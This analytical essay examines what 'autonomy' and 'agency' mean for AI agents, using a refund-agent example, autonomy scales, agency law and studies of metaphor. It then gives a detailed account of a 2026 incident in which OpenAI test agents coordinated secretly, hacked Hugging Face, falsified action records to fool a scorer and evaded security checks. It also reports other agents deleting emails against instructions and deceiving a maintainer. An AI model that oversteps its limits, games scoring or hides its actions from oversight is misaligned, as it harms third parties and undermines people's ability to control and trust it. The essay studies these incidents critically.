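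The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and in philosophy it usually means self-government. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises one view of human agency in which a dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why she eats when she is anxious and adopt a rule about it. Engineers mean something more modest. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from a definition used in robotics, the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. Something can be autonomous in one of these senses and not the other. A dishwasher can run without an operator but doesn't govern itself, and an employee can govern herself even if her manager checks everything she does.

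### One refund agent, five changes

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent follows a fixed procedure, checking the order number, whether the customer asked within 30 days and whether the warehouse has the item back. If all three checks pass, it pays a refund of up to £40. A clerk watches and can stop it at any time.

Suppose the clerk goes home for the night and nothing else changes. If the agent misreads the date on every order and handles 40 requests an hour, it could pay 560 wrong refunds in fourteen hours, or £22,400 if each is for the full £40. The £40 limit on each refund doesn't prevent this, because every payment is within it. The shop also needs a limit on the nightly total, and an alarm that stops the agent when refunds run far above the usual rate.

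If the clerk returns but the agent is told to settle each complaint instead of following a procedure, the agent can choose its means. It might ask for a photograph, offer a replacement or search the customer's old emails for a reason to refuse. Kanneganti, the chief technology officer of Aganitha AI, gave The New Indian Express the similar example of an agent that has to clean a house and may enter only by the front door, which is locked. An older system might stop there, but a more capable one might look for a spare key or another way in. Kanneganti also says that such a machine "will follow our directions faithfully", but an agent that enters another way has disobeyed the instruction to use only the front door. A shop that upgrades its model can therefore give the agent a wider choice of means without changing any permissions. The shop should limit which tools and records the agent can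 use, and test it on awkward cases before each upgrade.

Choosing ends is harder to recognise. Suppose the shop tells the agent to pay all valid claims, but it starts refusing some valid ones, which saves the shop money. The developer may have rewarded low refund totals during training, in which case this would be specification gaming and the remedy would be to change the scoring. Or the agent may pursue low costs wherever it works, whatever its instructions. This would be closer to choosing an end, though the goal would still have come from its training. Spending limits wouldn't help in either case, since refusing a refund spends no money. The shop would have to check a sample of refusals by hand, and the developer would have to test whether the agent still favours low costs when its instructions and tasks change.

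Raising the payment limit from £40 to £4,000 gives the agent more authority without changing how it works. Kanneganti thinks the difference between giving an agent information and giving it authority is crucial. The shop could require a clerk's approval for large sums, but that wouldn't have caught the overnight errors, which were all small.

The last change is to the shop's terms and conditions, which now make the agent solely responsible for its promises. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) recounts that the airline suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. Software can't pay compensation, so the customer would have had nobody to claim from. The safeguards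 here are legal and organisational. The shop has to answer for what its agent promises, keep a record of each decision and give customers a person to appeal to.

### Why one scale isn't enough

Engineers have spent decades trying to make this vocabulary more precise, mostly with numbered levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who proposed a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Later, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, applied levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent could gather and analyse the information for a refund request and carry out the decision, while a clerk chose whether to grant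 the refund.

They also wanted designers to consider the effects on people, such as lost skills and complacency. A clerk who has approved 400 correct refund recommendations in a row, for example, may stop reading them. But Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with their colleague Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The shop can't infer how carefully the clerk will choose from the fact that choosing is the clerk's job.

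The best-known levels are for cars. SAE International, an engineering society, defines them from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car drives itself in all conditions. At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. These levels work fairly well because driving is a narrow task and the main question is who is doing it at a given moment. Even so, the SAE standard advises against calling such cars "autonomous". One reason is that a car may depend on outside systems for important functions. Another is that even the most advanced car follows its programming and its user's commands, so it isn't self-governing.

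In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended abandoning levels of autonomy because it thought they drew attention to the computer and away from how people and computers share the work. Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, objected that autonomy has at least two dimensions: how well a machine can look after itself and how free it is from outside control. The refund agent that misreads dates all night has plenty of freedom but can't look after itself. A single level of autonomy would hide that combination, which the shop most needs to know about.

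### Newer scales for AI agents

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, while an observer can only watch and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and from its *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Limiting an agent's tools limits its agency, but an agent that can use only a calculator could still have a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background without supervision.

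This scale misses some of the changes to the refund agent. A clerk who can only watch and stop the agent already counts as an observer, so the agent is at or near the top level even before the clerk goes home. Raising the payment limit doesn't change its level either, though Feng and colleagues could fairly reply that the limit belongs under agency. They also propose certificates stating an agent's maximum level, which would be valid only for a particular set of tools and environment. But they allow the "user" to be another AI, so an agent that consulted a second agent about every refund would get a middle level even if no human ever saw a case.

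The test Feng and colleagues propose seems to measure the wrong thing. Evaluators would run the agent alone, then add help until it passed, and set its level by how much help it needed. A refund agent that made too many mistakes alone would get a low level, even if the shop let it run alone every night. The test measures how much supervision an agent needs, but the shop is at risk when the agent gets less than that. Feng and colleagues are more convincing about approval. They worry that bored users will approve everything, and point out that an agent which can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs none.

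Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four scales: autonomy, *efficacy* (how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Using separate scales helps distinguish AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. Both get level 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets only level 1 for efficacy because it can only affect a game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also match safeguards to each scale, which is close to what the refund example calls for. Highly autonomous agents may need continuous monitoring, for instance, while complex goals may require researchers to examine a model's internal reasoning.

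The details fit a refund agent less well. The efficacy scale divides environments into simulated ones, physical ones and "mediated" ones, where a person has to act on the agent's output. An agent that sends money directly through a bank's software doesn't fit any of the three. The top level of goal complexity also combines generating new goals with interpreting vague objectives. A refund agent told to "clear the backlog" has to interpret a vague objective, but it doesn't need to generate new goals.

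Two schemes from 2026 return to rating autonomy with a single number. The TrustX framework adopts Feng's levels. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels using four dimensions of authority, which it describes as complete and non-redundant. Even if each dimension could only be on or off, there would be sixteen combinations, too many for five levels to distinguish.

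The labels also conflict. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. In one, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while in Feng's, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A company that announces a "level 3 agent" therefore tells its customers very little. Whether fully autonomous agents are already in operation also depends on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* states that they are not, but Feng and colleagues illustrate their top level with an agent that researches and writes an economics report while the user has only an off-switch, and people can surely set that up already.

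### Rules for software or rules for agents?

In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, under that person's control. Desai and Riedl quote the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who wants society to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense" when it refers to software. Desai and Riedl disagree because, in their view, "software lacks agency". Agency law relies on consent and fear of penalties, and a program is capable of neither.

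They would rather rely on the way software is built. Programs communicate through *application programming interfaces* (APIs), which accept requests only in a set form, and whoever runs an API can demand identification or refuse a request. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to find references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book priced at $24 million because of a price war between two sellers' pricing programs. The credit card company declines the payment.

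This argument is strong when the danger is a large payment. If the shop's payment API rejects anything above £40, it will block a £4,000 refund whatever led the model to request it, and more reliably than the threat of being sacked would stop a clerk. The argument is weaker for the overnight errors. An API could cap the total, but it can't distinguish a deserved £30 refund from an undeserved one unless somebody gives it the facts and a rule for judging them. It may not detect wrongly refused claims at all, since a refusal needn't involve a payment request.

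The approach also depends on narrow interfaces. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, can get around some of these barriers because it can execute any command a person could type. They reply that it would still face identity checks, and that developers train most commercial models to avoid harm. But an agent with its user's passwords will pass the identity checks. Desai and Riedl also mention a security researcher at Meta whose OpenClaw agent ignored her instructions and deleted her emails. The experiments with insecure code show that further training can undo a model's good behaviour.

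Kasirzadeh and Gabriel defend the language of agency because these systems can work out and carry out a series of steps without detailed guidance, but they don't claim that this requires humanlike beliefs. Their description suits the refund agent that chooses its own means. A shop can't list every acceptable way to settle a complaint, and agency law has long dealt with incomplete instructions. Desai and Riedl describe a boss who tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant spends $150 on FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because someone in that position could reasonably believe that the boss had consented. If the refund agent offers an angry customer a £35 voucher, the shop can likewise ask whether a reasonable clerk with the same instructions would have thought this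 allowed, which it can't tell from a payment limit.

None of this requires the agent to be a legal person. Chopra and White argued in 2011 that increasingly independent software should eventually become one, but Desai and Riedl fear that companies would then use their software to escape liability. Air Canada's defence suggests that they are right to worry. Desai and Riedl disagree with some of their opponents about responsibility less than they seem to. They criticise Ayres and Balkin for writing as if programs had intentions, but concede that both scholars are really asking which people should be responsible.

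Desai and Riedl also borrow from agency law. They want developers to train agents to be loyal, so that an agent won't buy a record player for $350 from a favoured seller when another has the same model for $300. That is sensible when the agent works for the buyer. But the refund agent works for the shop, and if it were too loyal, it might refuse valid claims to save the shop money. Desai and Riedl also propose that an agent should disclose whether it is acting on the user's behalf, which would at least warn the customer.

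## Does the choice of words change what people believe and do?

People who object to calling an AI system "autonomous" or "emergent" usually assume that a misleading word gives readers false beliefs, and that those beliefs lead to bad decisions. But readers might ignore the word and look at the facts, or they might form a false belief and still act as they would have anyway. Researchers have tested how words about crime, cars and office software affect beliefs, but they have much less evidence about decisions.

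### A beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The researchers asked what Addison should do, and sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring police and building jails, and reform, such as improving schools and reducing poverty.

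They ran five experiments, the first on students at two Californian universities and the others on people recruited online.

| Where the metaphor appeared | What people were asked | Participants | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several phrases in the report | How to reduce crime | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| One word in the first sentence | How to reduce crime | 253 | 71% | 54% |
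| Only in a synonym task before the report | How to reduce crime | 235 | 64% | 65% |
| One word in the first sentence | Which issue to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| One word in the last sentence | Which issue to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

A gap of 17 or 18 percentage points means that the metaphor changed the answer of about one person in six. Hardly any of the students noticed its influence. Only 3% underlined the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them most, and most underlined the statistics. Thinking of a synonym for "beast" before reading the report did not change people's answers, so the word seems to matter only when it describes the problem.

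The results on what people wanted to investigate are the most relevant to AI incidents. Calling crime a "beast" made people more likely to look into the police or prisons, but only if the word came at the start of the paragraph they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think readers fit later information to the first description they get. If so, an engineer who hears that an agent "went rogue" before seeing any records might check different things from one who hears it afterwards. But the people in the study had only a paragraph about Addison to go on, and an engineer would normally have far more information.

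### The follow-up that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the one-word version contained other metaphors, such as Addison's "defense systems have weakened", which fits an attack by either a beast or a virus. They wrote a plainer text without these metaphors and added a version that simply called crime a "problem". They modeled their study on Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which people chose from a list of policies instead of writing their own answers.

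Steen and colleagues tested 253 people in the Netherlands and then three American samples of 259, 252 and 1,026. They found no effect of the metaphor in any sample, with or without the supporting phrases. In the largest experiment, they counted how many of each person's top two policies involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 after "beast", 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem".

Reading about crime at all seemed to matter more than the choice of word. In the two experiments that asked for people's views both before and after the report, average scores rose from 1.16 to 1.44 and from 0.75 to 1.15, whichever word the report used. Some of that rise may be due to a change in the question, which was first about the country's ten largest cities and then about a single city with a crime wave.

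Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the problem was one policy on the list, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. Both teams had counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated it 59 on average in 2011 but only 37 by 2014. The metaphor also affected this policy the most. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of Steen's largest experiment with a new one of their own, 32% of people chose it after "virus" and 20% after "beast".

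So the conclusion depends on how researchers classify neighbourhood watch. If it counts as enforcement, the virus metaphor made people keener on enforcement, contrary to the theory. If it counts as reform, 34.0% chose enforcement after "beast" and 29.6% after "virus", as the theory predicts. The new ratings are a decent reason to reclassify it, but a result that reverses when one policy is reclassified is weak evidence. A gap of 4.4 points among 876 people would also arise by chance about one time in six. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the gap significant in an analysis that adjusted for characteristics such as sex and political affiliation.

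Thibodeau and Boroditsky's better reply was an experiment that left out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education, and 61.0% chose patrols when crime was called a "beast", compared with 53.4% when it was called a "virus". The test was fair and the result supports their theory, but the gap is less than half the size of the original one. An experiment would need nearly a thousand people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting such a small effect. In 2011, they had claimed that the metaphor could make more difference than whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. In this experiment, Republicans were 22 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose patrols, nearly three times the effect of the metaphor.

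*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* did find the effect, so it is probably real but small, and it can easily disappear when researchers change the text or the list of answers.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky also doubt that "problem" is a neutral substitute for "beast", because changing the word changes how vivid the sentence is. It is similarly hard to find a neutral substitute for "rogue", because "misconfiguration" suggests a cause too.

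### What drivers thought "Autopilot" could do

The evidence from cars is closer to AI because it concerns the names of automated systems that people have to supervise. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, studied the names of five systems at level 2 on the SAE scale. A level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep paying attention. In 2018, interviewers telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers and asked each about two of the names, chosen at random (*What's in a name?*, 2020).

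In an IIHS survey whose interviewers didn't mention the manufacturers, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% for Nissan's "ProPilot Assist" and 27% for Cadillac's "Super Cruise", according to InsideEVs' *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* reports that 6% thought it would be all right to nap while using "Autopilot", compared with 3% for the other names.

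Because the names were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they affected the answers. The reason is less clear, since many drivers had probably heard of Tesla's system and may have been responding to its reputation as much as to the meaning of "autopilot". The survey also measured what people thought was safe, which may differ from what they do in a car. Digital Trends reported that Tesla, which had an interest in keeping the name, said its own research had completely different results. That could be true of Tesla owners, who have experience with the system, even if the name misleads other people.

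IIHS linked the survey to fatal crashes. In one, a Tesla Model 3 went under the side of a tractor-trailer in Florida. A preliminary federal investigation found that Autopilot was on and that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel. The name Autopilot may have encouraged the driver to trust the system too much, or he may have got used to a car that had always steered well. A new name would help only with the first problem.

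California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless accused Tesla of advertising its cars as though they had, or could have, something equivalent to autonomous driving. After a five-day hearing in 2025, an administrative law judge found that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. In the ruling, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the judge placed the name in a "long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

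The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* describes the department's decision of December 2025, which accepted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. The department put the manufacturing suspension permanently on hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name before it would suspend the licence to sell. Tesla stopped using the name, and Associated Press' *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state* (2026) reported in February that the department would not suspend the licence to sell.

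This is a clear case of a word having consequences for a company. But it adds little to the evidence about drivers, because a finding that an advertisement misleads people doesn't measure how they drive.

### "Algorithm" or "artificial intelligence"?

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested the terms that researchers use for software that makes or supports decisions. In their first study, 397 people, most of them British, each rated one of ten terms without any description of a particular system. The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed, 18% in how competent it seemed, and 14% each in how controllable and how humanlike it seemed. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as less controllable than "computer", "computer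 program" or "robot".

Some of these differences aren't mistakes, since computers really are more familiar than sophisticated statistical models. The term made no significant difference when people judged whether the system would do better than a human at thirteen tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to take every term to mean simply "not a human".

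Their second study is a better test because it kept the situation the same. In it, 622 participants read about a worker called Chris. In one story, he works in a factory and is told which machine part to check. In the other, he works in customer service and has his calls evaluated. The decision came from a manager or from a system with one of six names. Overall, people thought the decision was fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted both of these, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence".

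But "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of the six terms for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning work, so a term that reassures people about one use may not reassure them about another. Seven questions about whether the procedure was just, such as whether it was free of bias, showed no effect of wording. Langer and colleagues had measured trust and fairness with only one question each, and they think small effects of wording may cancel out over several questions.

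Langer and colleagues also argue that the choice of term can decide whether a study replicates. An earlier experiment by Lee had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an algorithm that assigned work. They got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the manager significantly more. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something besides wording must explain why that comparison came out differently.

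The study also can't show how the word "autonomously" affects people's trust, because it compared only different nouns. Participants in every version read that the decision was made "autonomously without human intervention".

### The metaphors people choose for themselves

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked American adults for their own metaphors by having them complete the sentence "AI is like…". They collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. Tools and brains were the most common comparisons, at about 10% each, followed by search engines at 9%. Only 57 people compared AI to a thief. Over that period, humanlike metaphors became 34% more common. The metaphors also became warmer by an automated measure, but the competence they implied fell by 8%.

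Cheng and colleagues overstate what these metaphors contribute when they write that the metaphors and the perceptions behind them "strongly predict" trust in AI and willingness to use it. They say these account for 21% of the variation in trust and 18% in willingness, but age, gender, ethnicity, use of AI tools and the date of the survey already explained 12% and 10%. Adding the twenty main kinds of metaphor raised these figures by only 3 and 2 points. Most of the rest came from scores for how humanlike, warm and competent each answer made AI seem.

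The survey also can't show whether the distrust or the metaphor came first. An illustrator who loses work to an image generator may come to distrust AI and then call it a thief, in which case a kinder metaphor wouldn't restore the trust. Cheng and colleagues cite the crime experiments as evidence that metaphors can change behaviour, but the participants only gave advice about an imaginary city.

### Would professionals react in the same way?

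The participants in these studies were students, drivers and members of the public who filled in surveys, and none were recruited because they build, buy or regulate AI. The studies measured effects on lay beliefs, some large and some close to zero, but they don't show whether a word changes what an engineer repairs or what an official requires. To find that out, we would need experiments on professionals or good evidence from actual cases.

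Word choice may affect experts less than other readers. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that a metaphor influences readers only when they need it to understand the subject, and the German study cites evidence that the effect is weaker among people who know the topic well. For example, an engineer who can read an agent's records and check its permissions doesn't need "rogue" or "misconfigured" to understand what happened.

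This protection may be weaker than it sounds. Even specialists often don't know why a model behaved as it did, so the label may fill a gap in their knowledge. And the people who set budgets or write rules may see only a summary of the incident. Like Addison's readers, they would have a few figures, a short description and a vivid word in the first sentence.

Grand words can also make people too trusting, as well as more afraid. The name "Autopilot" made drivers more willing to take their hands off the wheel. Calling an agent "autonomous" could similarly persuade a customer that it needs less supervision and a newspaper reader that it has plans of its own. These mistakes call for opposite corrections, and a survey that measured only general trust in AI could miss both if they cancelled out.

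An incident report can describe what the system did before labeling the cause, a precaution easy enough to justify on the present evidence. In the Addison experiments, a metaphor in the first sentence affected what people wanted to investigate, but the same metaphor in the last sentence had no detectable effect.

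## Were the AI agents of 2026 rogue, badly configured or something else?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Much of the press called the agents rogue, while OpenAI's critics blamed poor engineering. Outside investigators have since given an unusually detailed account of what the agents did, so we can check both explanations against it.

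From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would show what the models could really do, and that the models' actions were "unintended". About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

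Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised shared board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

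OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for solutions so they could cheat. *AI Safety* (2026) recounts that later investigations found they mainly sought information about how the test was scored. They could already produce the right answers, but they had wrongly inferred that OpenAI's scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw. The motives overlapped, though. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The November paper *Deviant Machines* (2026) still describes the motive as contested, because Hugging Face's own analysis pointed to the solutions.

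### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. They estimate that these cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. But many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors in its work. They also found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

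They had no access to the research model, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough.

These limits matter most for claims about what the agents understood. The figure of 700 is based on the agents' actions, whereas the evidence that they recognised the attack as out of scope comes from their written reasoning, which the investigators checked systematically in only 10 to 30 transcripts. In those, agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended, and none concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. Many agents evidently recognised that they were overstepping, but nobody has shown that all 700 did.

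### "Rogue"

*Is AI becoming feral?* (Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez) cites a headline in The Economist, "A horde of AI agents conspired against their creators," as an example of alarming coverage. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded a group that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, was using the word "rogue" months before the incident. His *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) applies it to systems that disobey instructions or resist shutdown. Its examples include an agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails against her instructions and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger admits that "we have no idea why" the Chinese agent did this, so it is too early to say that it had turned against anyone.

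The word "rogue" partly fits what happened in July. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, with a warning that other approaches would fail. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it. In three to six cases an agent considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none did.

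But that agent also gave a reason that "rogue" leaves out. ExploitGym's developers estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30–40% of its targets can't be attacked through the specified flaw. According to *Deviant Machines*, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about a fifth), and 93% of the discussion on the board concerned those tasks. Someone who hears only that the agents went rogue wouldn't think to check whether the tasks could be solved.

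"Conspired against their creators" also misleads readers about whom the agents were trying to fool. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* reports that the agents hid their tracks from human researchers. The investigators did find falsified records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts, but in the cases they examined, the agents' reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer. The investigators found plenty of reasoning about evading automated security checks, but very little about evading people. This is only mildly reassuring, because the human investigators had to rely on the same records.

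In other incidents, agents did deceive people. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on one of its tests, in which an agent invented several identities and used them to persuade a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. OpenAI agents also took over an old German wiki to exchange messages, and some posed as its administrator for reasons nobody knows. Techdirt calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and these plain accounts are more informative and more alarming than that word.

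Some incidents attributed to AI agents were not caused by them. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) checked 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. One headline had said that an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### A word that excuses companies

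Many critics of the word "rogue" object that it shifts the blame. Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, argues that it "lets companies like OpenAI off the hook". In TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026), Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable says that an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what its developers optimised it to do, but in a way they didn't anticipate. He dismisses "sci-fi debates about moral alignment" and wants developers to concentrate on permissions and isolation. He also wants regulators to enforce legal liability. Tenable sells security products, so Montel has an interest in this conclusion, just as Krueger's group has an interest in a more frightening one.

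OpenAI had warnings. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. On 4 July their activity caused an outage, and OpenAI paused some tests while it investigated. It then moved to a fresh copy of the affected service, which erased the old messages, and let the tests restart on 7 July. Agents had set up a new board by the next day.

California has since sued OpenAI, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested risky models in an insecure environment and ignored warning signs. It also claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but made only 27 of these cases public. The state has not yet proved any of this in court, and OpenAI says it has tightened its isolation and monitoring.

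Higgins has too little evidence for his view that OpenAI hadn't restricted its agents from hacking outside systems and may have wanted to see whether they would. He was writing mainly about later incidents, in which OpenAI agents got into Australian and American government sites. His evidence is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a review of the agents' internet access, but the post doesn't show what instructions the agents had. His claim is wrong about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and had told them which flaw to use. He could fairly reply that this instruction was closer to a scoring rule than a ban on hacking anyone else. TechRadar similarly suggests that companies wanted to see what agents would do to achieve an impossible goal, but nobody had meant the ExploitGym tasks to be impossible.

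Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack, but the lack of it can't fully explain why so many agents joined, because a few agents in the same badly isolated environment refused. One of them wrote that others were breaking into Hugging Face, called this "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't".

Experiments on more ordinary incidents suggest how the two causes combine. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a matching version that lacked only the hazard blamed in the original report. In one, the hazard was that a coding agent's tests used the live website's database, so running them deleted real data. Five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% without it. Removing the hazard therefore prevented almost all of the harm, but most runs with the hazard also ended safely, so the agent's decisions mattered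 too. Even with the hazard still present, a warning that named it and its consequence lowered the harm for every model, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That kind of warning might have helped much less in July, because many of the Hugging Face agents had already written that they were out of bounds. In 62 of the 72 incidents that caused real harm, by contrast, no attacker was involved and the agent had missed an ordinary danger while doing its task.

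The word "misconfiguration" has the same weakness when it is used to explain Anthropic's test incidents. TechRadar also lists Google's Gemini among the year's incidents, and says that in almost every case developers were testing models to their limits. Such testing may be why some safeguards were off, but that explanation doesn't fit the case of the Meta researcher, whose agent was handling her real email.

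### An objective without limits

Another description is that the agents pursued an objective without any sense of where to stop. Desai calls this the "WarGames problem", after the 1983 film in which a military computer treats nuclear war as a game it has to win. The problem is close to specification gaming, and it explains a lot of what happened in July. Many agents had an objective they couldn't achieve by the permitted method, and some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

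The scoring gave the agents little reason to stop. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an article in Fortune, reports that Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined the scoring with two co-authors. An agent that admitted it couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour. It can't be the only one, since an agent that refused to attack Hugging Face was scored by the same rules.

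Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help other agents. We wouldn't expect that of an agent concerned only with its own score. One agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated and then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had concluded that the scorer would fail it anyway, so the sacrifice was smaller than it sounds. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and to explain that, we need to know why they cooperated.

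### "Swarm", and whether the cooperation was spontaneous

CBS News defines an AI swarm as a group of AIs that work together towards a shared goal, which needn't be harmful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) uses the word in this neutral way to discuss what such agents might do if people deliberately set them to work on a worthwhile problem. But Krueger told CBS that the agents were like bees, which have a "hivemind" and might even be better viewed as a single mind. Understanding AI, an online publication, notes complaints that "swarm" makes a fairly neutral technical development sound scary or human, but defends the word because the agents were mostly clones working together. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further, describing three successive "AI civilisations", which Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, criticised as anthropomorphic.

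"Swarm" is accurate in the sense that CBS defines, but "hivemind" isn't, because the agents didn't act as a single mind. They divided up the work, but some acted as managers, and one of these sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents also came into conflict. One complained that its work had been overwritten, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person because it considered this social engineering.

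The group may have followed a simpler pattern than its members did. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent reported a breakthrough. From then on, knowing only that an agent was active on the board was usually enough to predict correctly that it would join. That is a start on the short description that structural emergence requires, but it comes from one incident. The agents that found the board were also usually already looking for ways to cheat, so we can't tell how much the group changed them.

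Understanding AI concludes that OpenAI's models did not adopt their cooperative habits spontaneously. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to achieve objectives together. He called this "a very difficult thing to train" and said that earlier reasoning models seemed to prefer working alone. OpenAI has written that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is true as far as anyone knows, but it only rules out a person giving the orders, not training that encouraged the agents to cooperate.

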